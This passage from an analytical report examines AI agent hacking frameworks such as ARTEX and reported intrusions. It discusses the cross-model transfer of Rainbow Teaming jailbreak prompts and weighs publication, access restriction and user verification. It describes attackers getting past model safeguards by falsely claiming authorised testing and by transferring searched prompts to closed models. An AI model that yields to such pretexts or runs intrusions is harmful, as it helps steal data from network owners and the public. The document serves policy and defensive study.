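The same thing had happened with ARTEX a few weeks earlier. Its developer published it on 26 July, attackers were using it by August, and the developer withdrew it on 8 October. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which the attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people. In some ARTEX intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a system.

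The FBI also describes a compromise of a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, but versions of its alert differ on how serious the compromise was. One says it "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' accounts. The versions in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) and YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) mention only attempted sign-ins. Until somebody confirms that the sign-ins succeeded, the weaker version is safer to rely on.

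Other reports describe a wider pattern:

- According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed a nearly autonomous attack in July 2026. AI agents mapped 21 connected government systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days.
- The security company CrowdStrike found four groups using Claude and DeepSeek models between May and August 2026. One of them compromised at least 15 organisations while targeting Argentine health care, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises an article in WIRED.
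- Google found that one criminal group had used several agents to build and launch a large operation to steal credentials in under six hours, as CyberInsider reports.
- Italy's cybersecurity agency observed attacks by teams of six agents, one of which coordinated the other five. They compromised large numbers of systems within hours, according to Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*.

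There is little doubt that attackers use these tools successfully, since government agencies in several countries and companies that compete with one another have reported it. The total scale is much less certain. CISA says it has responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, but it would not tell Greig how many federal agencies were involved (*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026). The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), published on 5 December, extends the warning from ARTEX to similar systems. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026).

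The reports also overlap. YAC News traces most of the FBI's case details to outside organisations, including Microsoft and CrowdStrike, so an incident that appears in both a company's report and a government alert may come from a single investigation. The companies also sell protection against the attacks they describe, which gives them a reason to emphasise the danger but also access to evidence that few others have.

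### Whether undirected search deters misuse

Samvelyan and colleagues argued that Rainbow Teaming would be of limited use to attackers because its search is undirected. An attacker often wants one particular result, which a search for many kinds of failure seldom produces.

In one of their experiments, they aimed the search at a public benchmark of 100 specific harmful behaviours and generated 1,000 prompts, spread evenly over the behaviours. They counted a prompt as successful if at least one of four responses was harmful. The search produced 7 of the 100 behaviours according to the benchmark's own classifier and 41 according to Llama Guard. An attacker who wanted one particular behaviour from the list would therefore have failed more often than not.

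But PAIR, a method that pursues one chosen behaviour at a time, did worse. With the same attacker model and twice as many prompts, it produced 1 behaviour according to the first classifier and 11 according to the second. The low numbers seem to reflect how hard it was to get specific results from the target, since a directed method had even more trouble. The experiment also shows that whoever runs a search of this kind can direct it by replacing the categories with a list of what they want.

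The argument fails more clearly for attackers who can use any weakness they find. Suppose a network has 50 possible weaknesses, and a search has a 2% chance of finding each one. An attacker who needs a specific weakness will probably fail, but one who can use any of them has a 64% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), if the chances are independent. Many criminals are also flexible about whom they attack, which improves their odds further.

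TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* explains that criminals used to prefer flaws in popular software because one exploit would work on thousands of targets. Few would spend days examining a single company's forgotten website or old in-house application. An AI agent can follow up every odd response with little effort, so these systems have become worth attacking. The FBI reports that ARTEX is good at finding and exploiting neglected systems such as supplier portals and employee applications.

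Spies fall in between. In the 2025 campaign, people picked the organisations and the model looked for ways in. Such attackers have a definite target but can use any weakness that leads to it, so a broad search suits them. The claim that undirected search deters misuse is most convincing when an attacker wants a chatbot to reveal one particular fact, and much less convincing when the aim is to get into a network.

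### Attacks that transfer

An attacker may also be able to use the results of a search without running one, because Rainbow Teaming's prompts kept about half their success rate, on average, when used on other models. These included GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model that played no part in the search. The table shows success rates judged by Llama Guard, counting the best of four responses.

| Model used in the search | Success on that model | Success on GPT-4o |
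|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 48% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 90% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 96% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 93% | 41% |

An attacker can therefore run the search on a freely available model, where the owner of the real target can't see the attempts, and send the target only finished prompts. Even for the worst pair of models in the study, with a transfer rate of about 1%, roughly one prompt in an archive of 100 would work on the target. That is a poor result for a tester, but it may be enough for an attacker who needs only one working prompt.

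The method's designers mention another protection, which is that the search takes two days of computing on a large cluster. Transfer weakens this protection too, because only the person who runs the search needs the cluster. Anyone who gets a copy of the archive can use it with almost no computing.

These results are from models released in 2023 and 2024. Attack prompts lose their value once developers train against them, as the retraining of Llama 2-chat 7B showed. A stolen archive is most dangerous before the target's owner does this retraining, and when used on other models whose owners never do it.

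### Who gains more

The traditional argument that attackers gain more is that they need only one weakness, whereas defenders have to fix all of them. Suppose a company finds and fixes 57 of its 60 weaknesses, or 95%. An attacker with a 50% chance of finding each of the remaining three still has an 88% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.5³).

But one weakness rarely gives an attacker everything he wants, so he usually has to take several more steps inside the network, and the defenders may catch him at any of them. If an attack takes five steps and the defenders have a 20% chance of noticing each, about 33% of attacks will go unnoticed (0.8⁵). Agents also tend to be conspicuous. The FBI says ARTEX generates a lot of traffic that may set off alarms, though its speed leaves defenders little time to respond. If an intruder takes the subscriber records in seven minutes, defenders who notice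 him after an hour are too late to prevent the theft.

Defenders have an advantage because they can search their own systems for flaws before the systems go online, with the source code and without having to hide. The maker of a program can also fix a flaw for all its users, while attackers have to break into each system separately. Defenders can check a suspected flaw on a copy of the system, but an attacker often has to test his guesses on the live one, where each wrong guess could get him noticed. The overconfidence that troubled the 2025 attackers mostly wastes a careful tester's time.

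A head start helps defenders only if they can repair flaws as fast as they are found. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the systems found more planted flaws than they repaired, so finding flaws was easier than fixing them even when both were automated. After a software maker publishes a repair, its customers still have to install it, and attackers can study the repair to find the flaw in systems that haven't been updated. AI models have a similar problem, since a new search still found weaknesses in Rainbow Teaming's target model after it was retrained.

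According to CISA, the frameworks "do not change" attackers' tactics or the vulnerabilities they target, but let attackers reach more organisations faster and try more ways into each. If so, familiar measures should still work, and CISA recommends prompt updates, stronger sign-in methods, fewer systems exposed to the internet and barriers between parts of a network. But many organisations have neglected these measures for years. TrustedSec describes custom applications that are scanned occasionally but never tested in a sustained way, because their owners' budgets go elsewhere. It argues that limited attention from attackers never counted as a security control.

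An owner can use the same cheap agents to test these applications before attackers do, and TrustedSec agrees that agents can support an experienced team. But it warns that "runtime is not coverage". An agent can run for days without testing whether one customer can see another's orders, so people still have to decide what needs testing.

The balance may also shift as attackers gain experience. Ian Gray of the intelligence company Flashpoint told Otto that criminals were still working out how to run the free frameworks, and that some on Russian-language forums were asking for tutors. He expects the larger change to come if somebody sells the attacks as a service. Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, reports a CrowdStrike warning from October that low-skilled hackers are likely to become much more dangerous within 12 months. Claudia Plattner,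 who heads Germany's cybersecurity agency, has warned of a possible "avalanche of new cyberattacks" if autonomous attacks become cheap.

None of this evidence directly measures whether attackers or defenders gain more from these tools. A successful attack may lead to a news story or a government alert, but break-ins prevented by repairs go unreported, so published cases make attackers look more successful than they are. The effect probably differs between defenders. A large software maker that has its own testers and can distribute repairs quickly could well gain more from these tools than its attackers do. A school or small supplier that can't keep its systems up to date faces more capable attackers and benefits little from the tools. For late 2026, the evidence supports the prediction about schools and small suppliers better than the one about large software makers.

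### Open publication

Developers of testing tools and models have to decide how much to release, and to whom. Publishing a tool openly lets small organisations and volunteers test their systems with it, and lets anyone examine the code and check its makers' claims. Attackers with enough money can build their own tools, as the 2025 group did, so keeping a tool private may hinder poorer defenders more than the most capable attackers.

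The main objection to open tools is that they help less capable attackers most. Italy's agency says the frameworks let inexperienced attackers achieve results that used to require skilled people. Attackers were using ARTEX within weeks of its release, and the warnings on both tools did little to stop them.

ARTEX remained easy to get after it was withdrawn from GitHub. Researchers at ReversingLabs examined 184 samples and sorted them into 11 families of modified copies. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that 8,427 ARTEX control panels were visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of these belonged to researchers and authorised testers, so the count doesn't measure attacks. It also doesn't show that withdrawal had no effect, since a new and fashionable tool might have spread even faster if it had stayed on GitHub.

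Withdrawing a tool can also endanger people who still want it. One package of ARTEX that circulated after the withdrawal contained a backdoor that gave outsiders control of any computer running it. People downloaded the package about 9,000 times. A tester who installed it inside a client's network could have given a stranger access to that network.

A developer can withdraw permission to use future versions but cannot recall the copies people already have, so a decision to publish is much harder to reverse than a decision to wait.

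### Withholding attack data

A more limited choice is to publish how a search works but keep the attacks it found private. This makes most sense when the attacks are ready to use and likely to work on other models, since someone who has only the method would still have to run the search. It is partly compatible with open science, because researchers can still publish success rates, coverage and a few harmless examples, such as Rainbow Teaming's trivia questions.

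The drawback, as with Tava's private attacks, is that other researchers can't check the results properly. Chouldechova and colleagues found serious problems in published comparisons of attack methods, and such problems are harder to spot when nobody can rerun the attacks. Other developers also can't train on the prompts that made Rainbow Teaming's target more resistant, which would be useful to them, particularly if the same prompts work on their models.

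Researchers can reduce this conflict by sharing the attacks privately with the owners of affected models and publishing them after the owners have had time to make repairs. Software researchers have long handled newly discovered flaws this way. It works less well for AI models, because retraining blocks particular attacks more reliably than it removes the underlying weakness. Samvelyan and colleagues compromised by putting additional example prompts on a public website. There is no good public evidence on whether withholding the rest of an archive has prevented attacks, and such evidence would be hard to obtain because researchers can't observe attacks that didn't happen.

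### Restricting the strongest models

ARTEX contains no AI model, so what it can do depends partly on which model its user connects to it. Model developers can therefore limit what it can do by restricting access to the models with the greatest hacking ability, or by blocking dangerous requests from ordinary users. This could give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers get equally capable models. That time may be valuable, since the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored far below GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench.

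One objection is that many attackers don't need the strongest model. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on attacker-controlled ARTEX systems, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, which are relatively cheap and showed no obvious resistance to penetration-testing requests. US developers can't control access to these models by restricting their own. CISA's observation that attackers still exploit familiar weaknesses also supports the objection, because an agent doesn't need to discover an unknown browser flaw if the target hasn't installed last year's updates.

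CrowdStrike's results are somewhat different. The four groups it studied mostly used versions of Claude, a closed model that Anthropic can monitor. Both findings may be unrepresentative. CrowdStrike could study these groups only because the groups had left their servers open to the public, and more careful attackers may prefer other models. Still, attackers evidently seek out closed models, so restrictions on those models could affect attackers.

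The other main objection is that restrictions can leave defenders without help. Anthropic made this argument in 2025 when explaining why it would keep releasing capable models after discovering the espionage campaign. The abilities that helped the attackers also help people detect and investigate attacks, and Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the campaign's data. This is a good reason to give defenders access, but a weaker reason to give everybody the same access, because a developer can offer the full abilities to some users and a more cautious version to the rest.

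### Checking who the user is

One way to choose which users get access is to check their identity or permission. This is attractive because it addresses what separates a tester from an attacker. ThreatBook took this approach when it withdrew the free version of CyberStrikeAI, and it now offers a closed edition to "verified enterprises only". The policy was only days old in early December, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

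Asking users whether they have permission is not enough. Anyone can claim to have it, so the claim gives a model or a network owner almost no information. The 2025 attackers posed as employees of security firms, and CrowdStrike's four groups often got past the models' safeguards by claiming to be doing authorised tests. The FBI warns that attackers' network traffic may also contain words such as "authorized".

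Checking documents or company registrations is harder to get around, but it shows who users are rather than which systems they are allowed to attack. An employee of a real security firm can still go beyond a contract, and a criminal can take over an honest customer's account. A stronger check would require users to prove that they control the target, for example by placing a code supplied by the service on the website they want to test. This works well for an owner testing a single site, but less well for an outside researcher who has found a flaw in open-source software that thousands of people use, since no one person can give permission for all of their systems.

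Any check will also make mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access to a restricted model, and 100 of them are attackers. If the check stops 90% of attackers and wrongly rejects 5% of honest applicants, it will admit 10 attackers and turn away 495 honest people. Independent researchers and testers in poorer countries will probably be over-represented among the 495, because they are less likely to have a well-known employer to vouch for them.

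A company that runs the model on its own computers can correct some of these mistakes later. Anthropic failed to recognise the espionage group at first but could still detect its activity, ban its accounts and warn its targets. Nobody can do this when an attacker runs a downloaded model on his own machine.
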